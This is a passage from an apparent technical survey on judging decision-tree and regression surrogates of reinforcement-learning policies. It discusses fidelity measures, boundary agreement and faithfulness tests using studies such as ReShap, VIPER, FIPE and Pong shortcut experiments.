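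The chart and the surrogate can also rank the same network's features differently. Qian and colleagues tested ReShap on LunarLander, where the features are physical quantities. Vertical velocity had the largest average Shapley value for all three agents, which seems reasonable for a landing task. But the linear regression for the DQN agent gave it the smallest weight of all eight features, 0.0293, compared with 0.938 for horizontal velocity. That regression performed terribly, so its weights are poor evidence about the network. Still, an analyst who used the chart to explain the regression formula would be confusing two different models.

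### The human study

ReShap includes a study of 50 people. Each participant got four states from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree for the PPO agent, and had to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They had run a similar study in October 2025 with 30 people who had training in reinforcement learning.

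Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. The task tests whether people can follow a tree, but not whether the tree matches the network, so a participant could answer all four questions correctly using a tree unrelated to the network.

The questions also don't fit the tree in the paper. That tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, so a participant couldn't take the first step. The questions do fit the October 2025 tree. For example, the values in the second question are 6,187.522, 765.015 and 6,892.513, which lead to action 7 in that tree. The participants therefore probably read the October 2025 tree, which the researchers had fitted to 36 points.

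Even the new tree is a shortened version of the one that ReShap evaluates. Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels for readability but used the full trees to measure returns and agreement. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the readable version would perform.

Qian and colleagues also used a language model to explain the new tree's decisions in words. The Atari features have no names, so the explanation of action 7 in Ms. Pac-Man could state only that feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs.

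### Returns and agreement

The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's return. It leaves out the A2C agents in the two Atari games.

| Game | Network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
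| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The missing A2C agents each took a single action in all their recorded episodes. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so the tree is a single leaf and the linear regression is the constant 8. In Road Runner, the agent took action 4 in all 278,159 states. Any surrogate can trivially match such an agent, and Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative.

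Linear regression does badly because it treats action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If similar states are split evenly between the left and right engines, the regression predicts 2, the main engine, which the network may never fire in those states. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this use of regression is ill-posed. Their logistic regression avoids the problem by giving each action its own score.

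The large percentages for LunarLander should be interpreted with care. Returns in this game can be negative, and Qian and colleagues describe the A2C and DQN agents as weaker than the PPO agent. When a network's own return is close to zero, even a moderate difference is a very large percentage of it.

The DQN agent in LunarLander is the clearest case where return and agreement rank the surrogates differently. The tree takes the same action as the network in 78.0% of states but earns 45.6% of the network's return. The logistic regression agrees in 73.0% of states and earns 198.4% of the network's return.

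Qian and colleagues respond by making return their main measure and agreement a secondary one. This works well if the goal is to replace the network with a simpler controller. Agreement is the better main measure for finding where the network's action changes, but both surrogates may be too inaccurate for that, since even the tree's action differs from the network's in more than one in five states.

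## Fidelity: agreement with the policy's actions

A surrogate can show where a network's action changes only if it takes the same actions as the network. There are several ways to check this, and they can give very different results for the same surrogate.

### Matching actions

The most common measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the network take the same action. Qian and colleagues write it as

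$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

where $\pi$ is the network, $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate and $S$ is a set of states. Each term is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't.

The result depends on which states are in $S$. The four-leaf braking tree with distance at the root agrees with the policy on 86.6% of all inputs. At 10 m/s it agrees at every distance, but at 6 m/s it agrees at only 70% of them. Averaging over the states the network visits, the states the surrogate visits or an even sample of the whole range would probably give three different percentages.

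High agreement can also be easy to achieve. Suppose the car continues in 98% of recorded states because most driving doesn't require braking. A surrogate that never brakes then agrees with the network 98% of the time, even though it has no action boundary. A tree with 99% agreement only halves the errors of this baseline. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action in every recorded state, a surrogate that always chooses that action has 100% agreement.

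Measuring agreement separately for each action makes the problem obvious. The surrogate that never brakes agrees with the network in every state where the network continues and in none where the network brakes.

### Probabilities and continuous actions

If a network outputs action probabilities, comparing only the most probable actions can be misleading. Suppose the only actions are braking and continuing, and the network brakes with probability 0.51 and the surrogate with 0.49. Their most probable actions differ, although they behave almost identically. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.51, their most probable actions match, but the network almost always brakes and the surrogate brakes only about half the time.

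The total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, handles both cases correctly. It is 0.02 in the first and 0.48 in the second. Comparing randomly drawn actions would be a mistake because even a perfect copy would often fail to match. If the policy and its copy both brake with probability 0.6, their draws agree only 52% of the time.

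Continuous actions, such as steering angles, almost never match exactly, so researchers measure the size of the error. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules with slanted boundaries to policies with continuous actions, reports the mean squared error on test data separately from the ratio of the surrogate's reward to the network's. The mean squared error depends on the units of the action. $R^2$ removes this dependence by dividing the error by the variance of the network's actions and subtracting the result from 1.

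*DreamTest* (2026) uses $R^2$ to evaluate a surrogate that imitates both an agent and its environment. The surrogate's actions had an $R^2$ of 0.82 on a parking task, 0.79 on a simulated humanoid and 0.64 on a small car that steers by camera. An $R^2$ of 0.82 means that the typical error is 42% of the standard deviation of the agent's actions, and at 0.64 it is 60%. The surrogate was accurate enough for choosing the situations most worth testing in a full simulator, which is the purpose of *DreamTest*, but it would be a poor basis for saying where the car's steering changes from left to right.

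An average error also does not reflect the order of the actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree to a network that balances a pole by applying a continuously varying force. On the same recorded states, the tree's forces closely followed the network's. But each leaf could output only one fixed force, and when the tree controlled the pole, it switched rapidly between force levels, while the network's force varied smoothly.

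### Agreement near the boundary

The 50-leaf braking tree agrees with the policy on 99% of inputs. It divides distance into intervals 1.6 metres wide and brakes above a fixed speed threshold in each. The policy's threshold is $d/2$, which rises by 0.8 m/s across an interval. The tree's threshold is therefore too high at the near end of each interval and too low at the far end, by up to 0.4 m/s.

All of the tree's errors lie within 0.4 m/s of the true braking speed, a band that contains 4% of inputs. At a given distance, the band is 0.8 m/s wide and the tree is wrong on an average of 0.2 m/s of it, so the tree agrees with the policy on only about 75% of the band.

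| Inputs included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All | 99% |
| Within 1 m/s of the braking speed | 90% |
| Within 0.4 m/s | 75% |
| Within 0.2 m/s | 62% |
| Within 0.1 m/s | 56% |

Agreement falls towards 50% as the band narrows. This would happen with any tree whose thresholds are even slightly off, because close enough to the boundary the tree is right on one side and wrong on the other. Agreement near the boundary therefore means little unless the analyst also gives the width of the band.

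The gap between the surrogate's boundary and the network's is often a clearer measure of fidelity, because an engineer can easily judge whether a difference in metres matters. At a given speed, the analyst can use bisection to find the distance at which each stops braking, then subtract one from the other. For the 50-leaf tree, the difference is at most 0.8 metres and averages 0.4 metres.

With many features, the analyst can run the same search between pairs of recorded states where the network takes different actions. If the surrogate takes the same action at both ends of a pair, it has missed that part of the boundary. If the network outputs scores, the analyst can also define the band by the gap between the two highest scores, which avoids combining metres and metres per second into one distance.

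### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Some measures count a disagreement more heavily if it would cost more reward. VIPER's weights, for example, raise the 50-leaf tree's agreement to 99.98%.

Where VIPER uses the cost of the worst possible action, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, use the cost of the action the tree actually takes. They compute it from the advantage,

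$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ once and then follow the network than to follow the network throughout. With three actions worth 10, 9.9 and −90, choosing the second therefore costs only 0.1, compared with 100 under VIPER's weights.

Their method, Dpic, builds a tree that minimises the total cost over the states the network visits. This worked well only for large trees, so a second version adds a fixed charge $\alpha$ for every disagreement:

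$$\sum_s \Big[-A(s,\hat\pi(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) \ne \pi(s)\}\Big].$$

In tests on three control tasks, with trees of six sizes for each, one of the Dpic variants earned the highest return in 15 of the 18 comparisons with other methods. This slightly overstates the performance of the second variant, because $\alpha$ was chosen from five values according to the return.

The average cost is useful to someone who plans to replace the policy with the tree. For someone trying to locate the boundary, it has the same weakness as VIPER's weights, because a mistake right at the boundary has zero cost. The fixed charge partly corrects this.

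### How small errors grow

A tree's mistake can take the agent to states missing from the tree's training data, and agreement on the states the network visits doesn't measure what happens after that. Even a tree with 99% agreement and independent errors has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

How much damage the tree's errors do depends on the task. If the braking tree brakes slightly late, the car gets closer to the obstacle than it would with the network driving. But that also takes it further into the region where the tree brakes, so the error corrects itself. In Pong, however, a paddle that starts moving too late may be unable to reach the ball.

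Li, Yu and colleagues tested this on Pong with trees limited to size 80. They compared standard VIPER, which repeatedly collects states while the tree plays, with a version that learned only from the network's games. They report that the second version had equivalent fidelity but scored −7.6, compared with a perfect 21.0. They give no figure for the fidelity and don't say whether it refers to actions or to visited states.

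They also used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how closely the states each tree visited matched those the network visited. It compares how similar states are within each recording with how similar they are between the two recordings, and it is zero if both policies visit the same states equally often. Dpic, which learned only from the network's games, scored 0.0871, while standard VIPER scored 0.3445. The two methods earned similar returns, so Dpic's tree seems to have played more like the network. These values have no natural unit and depend on how the analyst defines similarity, so they are useful only for comparison with values computed the same way.

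Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that VIPER's extra states can make a tree less like the network it imitates. The network never encounters some of these states, but they still affect which tests the tree uses. An analyst with a small tree therefore has to choose between describing the network's normal behaviour more accurately and describing how the network would respond to the tree's mistakes.

Two policies can visit the same states and still take different actions. For example, if two cars drive around a circular track at the same speed in opposite directions, and position is the only feature, they visit the same states equally often but never take the same action.

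### Rewarding agreement during training

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER's loss favors reward over fidelity. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

$$G_t - c\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2.$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight given to agreement. In each round, the method collects data while the network and the surrogate share control. It then fits a new surrogate and keeps it if its penalised return is higher than the old one's.

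The tests of FIPE used battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the network controlled three or eight marines. Each figure below comes from ten training runs with 20 games each.

| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 marines | Games won, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Games won, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
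| Tree, FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

With three marines, FIPE's tree agreed with the network much more often than the other trees did and won more games. This is good evidence that rewarding agreement can increase it without reducing performance. With eight marines, FIPE's tree was only slightly better than the others on both measures.

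The last two columns also show that surrogates with similar average agreement can differ widely in how often they win. All five agreed with the network between 76% and 80% of the time, but one won almost no games and another won nearly four fifths of them. The surrogates evidently disagreed with the network in different situations, or made different mistakes when they did.

Liu and colleagues also average reward and agreement into a single score. This makes it harder to tell what a surrogate is good for, because one that plays well but often disagrees with the network can get the same score as one that plays worse but imitates the network closely.

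### When a surrogate earns more than the network

Return is the easiest measure to collect, since the analyst only has to let the surrogate play. An identity that Li, Yu and colleagues use shows how return is related to agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[G_0] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_0] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The surrogate's expected return equals the network's plus the advantages of the actions the surrogate takes. If the network always takes the same action in a given state, the advantage of that action is zero, so any extra return comes from states where the surrogate disagrees with the network. The two can also disagree and still have equal returns, because gains in some states can cancel losses in others, and some disagreements don't affect the return.

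In the acrobot task, for example, a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line, and each step subtracts one point from the return. The network averaged −102.0. Li, Yu and colleagues limited some trees to a single test, which let them use only one of the six features and two of the three actions. Except for those fitted to Q-values, the single-test trees averaged between −79.0 and −97.0. Someone who chose a surrogate by its return would prefer one of these trees to a perfect copy of the network.

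Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, found something similar with automatic gearboxes. They trained 34 networks to choose gears and fitted trees of various depths to each, using an even grid of vehicle speeds, engine speeds and pedal positions. Some shallow trees got better fuel economy than their networks, which the researchers attribute to errors that happened to help. The trees' performance settled close to that of the networks at a depth of about nine.

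One tree with three levels of tests kept within the permitted speeds for the whole test drive, while the network it imitated had eight speed faults. The tree got 40.9 miles per gallon, compared with the network's 46.5. At one point, the tree changed down to fifth gear at high speed while the network stayed in eighth. An engineer who read the tree as an account of the network would wrongly conclude that the network makes this change. Laflamme and colleagues note that engineers could spot the odd entry and correct it by hand, which is an advantage if the tree will control the gearbox.

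Some large evaluations still rely mainly on return. Kohler and colleagues judged their roughly 40,000 distilled policies by return, size and computing time per action, but did not measure how often the policies agreed with their teachers. The distilled policies almost always matched their teachers' returns on classic control tasks, but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games, even with the best training method. Only policies below a certain complexity solved Pong.

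Their evaluation tests whether a simple program can replace a network, but it can't show which programs best describe the networks they came from. If some surrogates can outperform the network, picking the highest-scoring one from a large collection favors those that differ from the network in ways that happen to improve their scores.

Kohler and colleagues report returns on a scale where 0 is a random agent's return and 1 is the teacher's. This avoids the kind of inflated percentage that may have affected ReShap's LunarLander results. For example, if the teacher earns 5, a random agent −200 and a surrogate 10, the surrogate earns 200% of the teacher's return but scores only 1.02 on this scale.

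### Four levels of testing

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) sets out a stricter way to test surrogates. It studies groups of language-model agents, each with a position on a circle. At every step, each agent reads a description of where the others are and chooses to advance, stay or move back. A run with 17 agents and 100 steps takes 1,700 queries, so the researchers wanted a model that used less compute to predict the agents' action probabilities.

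They fitted separate surrogates for three ways of describing the positions. One description was a short numerical summary. The other two were histograms, one labelled by the centre of each bin and the other by its edges. None of the surrogates was a decision tree, but the same tests make sense for trees:

1. **Repeatability.** Do the responses to an input stay similar when the researchers query the language model again in a separate batch?
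2. **New inputs.** Does the surrogate predict responses to inputs that were not in its training data?
3. **Coverage.** When the agents interact, do they reach states similar to those in the training data, and did the language model respond consistently to those similar states?
4. **New runs.** If the surrogate controls a whole group, does the group behave like a new group of language-model agents?

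All three surrogates met the criteria for new inputs, which are all that an ordinary fidelity test checks, but both histogram surrogates failed on coverage. For the version labelled by bin centres, none of the 36 states the researchers checked had adequate support in the training data. For the version labelled by bin edges, every state had an exact match, but the language model's responses to similar states were often inconsistent. Only 5.3% of the 1,430 states with 16 other agents passed.

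The surrogate for the numerical summary had adequate coverage, but it overestimated how often the language model would stay. In 30 states from real group runs, the model never chose to stay, while the surrogate gave staying an average probability of 0.13. Ezaki and colleagues revised the surrogate, which reduced that probability to 0.03, and then compared both versions with 44 new group runs. The revised version predicted the agents' activity and final alignment better on average, though its predictions did not improve for every outcome.

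Repeatability is automatic for a deterministic network. Coverage is a useful addition to the usual tests for trees, because an analyst can check it before relying on a tree's behaviour in unfamiliar states. An analyst with query access can also fix poor coverage easily by running the network on the poorly covered states and adding its outputs to the training data, as DAgger does.

### What to report

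A useful fidelity report for a surrogate would include:

- **The states tested.** The report should say whether the network or the surrogate was in control and how many separate episodes the states came from. Thousands of nearly identical frames from a few episodes provide much less evidence than their number suggests.
- **The outputs compared.** These might be actions, probabilities or continuous values, with units where they apply.
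- **A baseline.** The report should give the agreement of a surrogate that always takes the network's most common action, along with the tree's agreement for each action separately.
- **Accuracy at the boundary.** This could be agreement within a band of stated width, or the distance between the surrogate's boundary and the network's.
- **Behaviour in control.** The report should give the surrogate's return, its agreement with the network in the states it reaches, and how similar those states are to the network's own.
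- **How the analyst chose the surrogate.** Picking the best of many on one set of episodes makes its results there look too good. Kohler and colleagues avoid this by running their selected policies again on 100 new episodes.
- **The version that people read.** If the printed tree is a shortened version, it needs its own fidelity figures.
- **Agreement in each leaf.** A reader interprets a tree one leaf at a time, and an overall average can hide bad leaves. In the 50-leaf braking tree, agreement is 99.5% in the best leaves but only 75% in the worst, one of which covers distances under 1.6 metres and speeds under 0.4 m/s.

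## Faithfulness: whether the surrogate uses the same inputs

A tree can score well on all of these measures and still test inputs that the network ignores. But researchers often treat a surrogate's tests as a list of the inputs the network uses. For example, Saulières describes a framework that fits a tree to an agent and then derives feature importance and causal relationships from the tree.

### From agreement to shared inputs

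The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The surrogate takes the same actions as the network in the states the network visits.
2. The surrogate uses feature $i$.
3. Therefore, the network uses feature $i$.

The braking policy is a counterexample. In ordinary driving, its 50-leaf tree matches it on 99% of inputs whether the tree's distance tests use the first sensor, which the network uses, or the second, which the network does not use. When the tree uses the second sensor, the premises hold about as well as they ever do in practice, but the conclusion that the network also uses that sensor is false.

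The difference between the two trees shows up when a sensor fails. If the second sensor sticks at 40 metres, the network brakes as before. The tree that reads this sensor now brakes only above 19.6 m/s, so it fails to brake in almost all the cases where the network does, and the two agree on about half of inputs.

| Condition | Agreement, tree on first sensor | Agreement, tree on second sensor |
|---|---|---|
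| Both sensors work | 99% | 99% |
| Second sensor sticks at 20 m | 99% | 75% |
| Second sensor sticks at 40 m | 99% | 52% |
| The two readings vary independently | 99% | 67% |
| First sensor sticks at 40 m | 98% | 50% |

The last row is the dangerous one because the network never brakes there, but an engineer who relied on the tree for the second sensor would expect it to brake normally.

### Premises that would make it valid

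A feature the surrogate uses is also relevant to the network if the surrogate and network agree on the right inputs. If the surrogate uses a feature, it gives different actions for some pair of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the network agrees with the surrogate on both inputs, the network's action changes too, so the feature is relevant to the network. Recorded driving contains no such pair for either distance sensor, because the two readings always change together.

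An analyst usually has an agreement rate and not a single perfect pair. Suppose that redrawing feature $i$ at random, with the other features fixed, changes the surrogate's action in a share $p$ of cases. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of the original inputs and $\varepsilon'$ of the altered ones, then

$$\text{share of cases in which the network's action changes} \;\ge\; p - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'.$$

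Each braking tree changes its action a third of the time when the sensor it reads is redrawn. The tree that reads the first sensor agrees with the network in 99% of cases both before and after the redraw, so the network's action must change in at least 31% of cases. The tree that reads the second sensor agrees with the network in 99% of cases before the redraw but only 67% after. This puts the lower bound just below zero, so it doesn't show that the network's action ever changes.

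Agreement on visited states is enough to show that the surrogate uses the same inputs if those states include every combination of feature values, and each combination occurs often enough that errors on it would noticeably lower the agreement rate. Few environments meet this condition. Assuming that training favors simple rules doesn't help either, because $d < 2v$ and $d' < 2v$ are equally simple.

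The opposite inference, that the network ignores a feature because the tree omits it, is harder to justify. The tree has to match the network over the whole input range, since the feature could affect the network's action wherever the two disagree.

### Changing an input and watching the network

The most direct test follows from the definition of relevance and consists of changing one input and observing the network's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly defines importance as the effect on the prediction of altering a group of features according to a fixed rule.

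The choice of rule can decide the result. For example, a braking network might use the smaller of two distance readings. When both sensors read 10 metres and the car is travelling at 15 m/s, raising either reading to 40 metres has no effect, because the other is still 10. An analyst who tested only failures that raise a reading, one sensor at a time, would conclude that the network ignores both. When both sensors read 35 metres at the same speed, lowering either reading to 10 makes the car brake.

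Images need more care, because changing a named feature means changing many pixels consistently. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters pixels without altering the state of the game, as when a saliency method blurs part of the screen. The network may never have seen anything like the result.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game's state but keeps the concept under study, as when the researchers mirror the whole scene.
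- A "fat-hand" change alters other things that matter as well. Moving the player to a new position, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy.

The researchers used versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them set the game's state directly, so the game itself drew every altered frame. In Amidar, the saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, held it fixed or made it count down from 3,000. These edits lowered the agent's reward, but the score's saliency stayed close to its normal pattern in every case. The change in saliency had a correlation of 0.04 to 0.27 with the change in reward. The maps had correctly marked the score as relevant, but they gave almost no indication of what would happen when it changed.

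Another test checked the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 recorded frames, distance and saliency were at most weakly correlated, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed saliency. This is good evidence against that reading of the maps, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to nearby enemies, because the researchers measured saliency and not the action. The sprite-swapping test on Atari networks did record the action, so it is more useful for finding which inputs a network uses, even though it had no random control.

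### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Researchers can also change the environment so that two features are no longer correlated. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this after a surrogate tree produced an unexpected result.

Their agents receive a list of objects. Hand-written functions use this list to calculate quantities such as speeds and distances. A small network chooses the action from these quantities, and VIPER then turns the network into a tree. In Pong, the tree chose moves by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

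The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They suggest that the opponent's paddle is a more reliable cue than the ball because the ball flickers.

One experiment tested whether agents relied on the opponent's paddle by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the study's own agents and ordinary pixel-based ones fell to the level of random play. Importance maps for the pixel-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which had made their play look sensible.

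The surrogate had therefore pointed to a real dependence that the maps did not show. But hiding a paddle also produces frames unlike any in training, and a network might fail for that reason alone. A second version of the game is more convincing, because the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that used only the ball and its own paddle should do at least as well as before, since the opponent is easier to beat.

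Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on this version. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Training algorithm | Normal Pong | Opponent stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Scores collapsed for five of the six. The IMPALA agents lost only three points, and the 95% confidence intervals for their two scores overlap. All six seem to have used the correlation very differently, even though they learned from the same game. A tree fitted to recorded games could test the opponent's paddle for all six and match their actions well. It would probably identify the inputs correctly for the DQN agents but not for the IMPALA agents, and no one could tell the difference from the recordings.

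The same study found similar contrasts in other games. In Breakout, turning all the bricks red left the PPO agents' score about the same, at 413 compared with 391, while turning the paddle and ball red cut it to 4. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut the DQN agents' score from 4,173 to 475, but cut the PPO agents' score only from 1,406 to 1,158.

Blüml and colleagues also checked whether their changes had made the games harder. More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games, then played both the original and a changed version. Scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

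The researchers conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This is a stronger claim than saying that an input is relevant to the agents' actions, and some of the tests don't establish it. In one version of Kangaroo, the researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player, and the PPO agents' score dropped from 13,525 to zero. The agents' actions evidently depended on something that changed, but the agents might have learned a sensible response to monkeys without learning how to play when there are none. The Pong test is easier to interpret because it changes one object's movement and leaves everything the agent needs on the screen.

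A steady score is weaker evidence than a fall in score, because different actions can earn the same return. Before calling a feature irrelevant, an analyst should compare the actions directly.

### Not needed and not used

Delfosse and colleagues also trained Pong agents without the opponent on their list of objects. These agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for agents that had it, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. The task therefore does not require the opponent's position, although the earlier agents used it. To test whether an existing network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature for that network, because retraining an agent without it only tests whether the task requires it.

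Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, contains both kinds of experiment. For cart-pole, it ranked the four features by their importance in trees fitted to the networks, and again by a gradient method that multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it. The gradient method uses the network's internals. The two rankings were:

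| Rank | Trees | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angular velocity | Position |
| 2 | Angle | Angular velocity |
| 3 | Velocity | Velocity |
| 4 | Position | Angle |

The cart's position is first in the gradient ranking and last in the other. To compare the rankings, Stieger trained new agents without the lowest-ranked feature from each. Agents without position did as well as agents with all four features, but every DQN agent trained without the angle failed. Stieger infers that the gradient ranking for cart-pole may be flawed.

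This inference doesn't follow, because the retrained agents are different networks. The original agents may well have used position, perhaps to keep the cart near the centre of the track, as Stieger suggests elsewhere in the thesis. Changing the position in their input would have shown whether they did. The PPO agents also almost always succeeded without the angle, so whether a feature is "needed" can depend on the training algorithm as well as the task.

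The thesis's main application is a neural policy with 37 inputs that controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in an office building. Stieger could not retrain the policy because he could not run the building simulation. Instead, he kept the nine most important inputs, replaced each of the others with its long-term average, and compared the network's outputs with and without the replacement over a year of data.

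The network chose the same control strategy 97% of the time. Its temperature settings changed by about 0.75 °C on average, its humidity settings by 3.4 percentage points and its share of fresh air by 4 percentage points. Stieger concludes that the building could do without more than 70% of its sensors.

This experiment does test use, and it shows that the network depended only weakly on the other 28 inputs that year. It doesn't show that the network ignores them. If the network ignored all 28, its outputs would not have changed at all, so every change of strategy proves that at least one of them is relevant. Averages can also hide an input that matters only at extreme values, such as outdoor temperature in a severe frost.

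The experiment also doesn't show that nine inputs are enough to control the building. The recorded data came from the policy with all its inputs. If the reduced version were in control, a slightly different temperature setting would change the next readings, and the differences could grow or shrink over time.

Stieger also fitted trees to the heating policy. The classification tree matched the policy's choice of strategy 90% of the time. He describes the nine-input network's errors as consistently lower than those of the trees. Its average errors for temperature, humidity and fresh air were lower, but its error was larger on six of the nine individual settings.

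The trees and the gradients both identified carbon dioxide levels, which rise when people are in the building, as important inputs, but they differed on the zone. Both trees tested the level in zone 4 first, while the gradient ranking put zone 2 first and zone 4 fifth. If people arrive and leave at similar times throughout the office, the levels will rise and fall together, and a tree can use one zone's level in place of another's. Replacing 28 inputs at once can't show which zone the network relies on. An engineer who planned to remove the sensor in zone 2 would have to freeze that reading alone to see whether the network relies on it.

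### Networks with a known rule

Researchers testing a surrogate on an ordinary network have no known correct answer about which inputs the network uses. They can get one by building the network around a rule they chose, as with the Atari networks that received hint pixels.

*XAI-Units* (2025) provides models whose formulas are specified, so the inputs they use are known. It also calculates the correct credit for each input, but only relative to a baseline. For the braking policy, changing the baseline could move all the credit from distance to speed. A method that names the right inputs can therefore score low on such a test because it uses a different baseline.

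*AGOP-IxG* (2026) instead trains networks on artificial data. Each data set has 5,000 examples with 20 features, most of which are pure noise. In the simplest set, only the first five features determine the correct class. The benchmark calculates the correct credit for each of the five by multiplying the feature's weight for that class by the feature's deviation from its average, taking the absolute value, and dividing by the sum of these values for all five.

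These weights come from the rule that generated the data, and the trained network may have learned a different rule. It classified about 921 of 1,000 test examples correctly in the simplest dataset and about 840 in the one with interacting features. The benchmark scores attribution methods only on the examples the network classified correctly, but a network can choose the right class while giving some weight to noise. A method that correctly reported this would score lower.

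Noise is also an easy distractor, because it doesn't help predict the network's output and a surrogate is therefore unlikely to test it. A duplicate input is a much harder test of faithfulness. For the braking network, an analyst could fix the second sensor's weights at zero, fit many trees to recorded driving with the columns in random order, and count how often the trees test the second sensor. If CART breaks ties by column order, the trees would test that sensor in about half of their splits on distance.

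### When a tree can be recovered from a network

Some networks may compute a decision tree internally. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asks when an analyst can recover that tree in a reasonable time. He judges the result by how rarely the tree and the network disagree on a given distribution of inputs. He also studies how much it helps that a distillation algorithm gets the network itself, and not only the labelled examples used in ordinary learning.

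If a network depends on only a few yes-or-no features, an analyst can find them by querying it. Suppose five of 100 features matter. The analyst tries random inputs until two give different outputs, then builds a third input that takes half of the differing features from one and half from the other. The third output must differ from at least one of the first two, so the analyst keeps the third input and the one whose output differs from it, then repeats the process. After about seven steps, the pair differs in a single feature, which is therefore relevant. Under a standard conjecture, learning the same five features from noisy examples would take on the order of $100^5$, or ten billion, operations.

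A tree is harder because it can use many features, even if it uses only a few for any one input. A tree with five levels can test 31 different features, and a table of every combination of their values would have over two billion rows. Boix-Adserà cites a proof that recovering a tree from queries alone is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is fast in every case. For inputs drawn uniformly at random, the best known query method is faster but still not quite efficient.

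His own method therefore uses the network's activations. It assumes that each partial path through the tree, such as "feature 3 is on and feature 8 is off", can be calculated as a weighted sum of the activations. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of activations and $\text{AND}_S(x)$ is 1 when input $x$ satisfies all the tests on path $S$ and 0 otherwise, the assumption is

$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \text{AND}_S(x), \qquad \|w_S\| \le \tau.$$

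The limit $\tau$ stops the weights from becoming arbitrarily large. The method works like this:

1. Start with the empty path.
2. Extend each path by one more test, trying every feature with both answers.
3. For each extended path, fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts whether an input satisfies it. Drop the path if the fit is poor.
4. Repeat until the paths reach the chosen depth.
5. From the surviving paths, assemble the tree that best matches the network's outputs.

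The method needs internal access because of step 3. With 100 features and five levels, there are about 2.5 billion possible paths. Boix-Adserà proves that activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of these paths with small weights, so the list of paths stays manageable.

He tested the method on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs, using five trees for each depth. This is also a planted-rule test, but here the network has to learn the rule.

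| Depth of planted tree | Paths kept at each level | Agreement of recovered trees | Share of possible paths checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97% to 100% | 0.02% |

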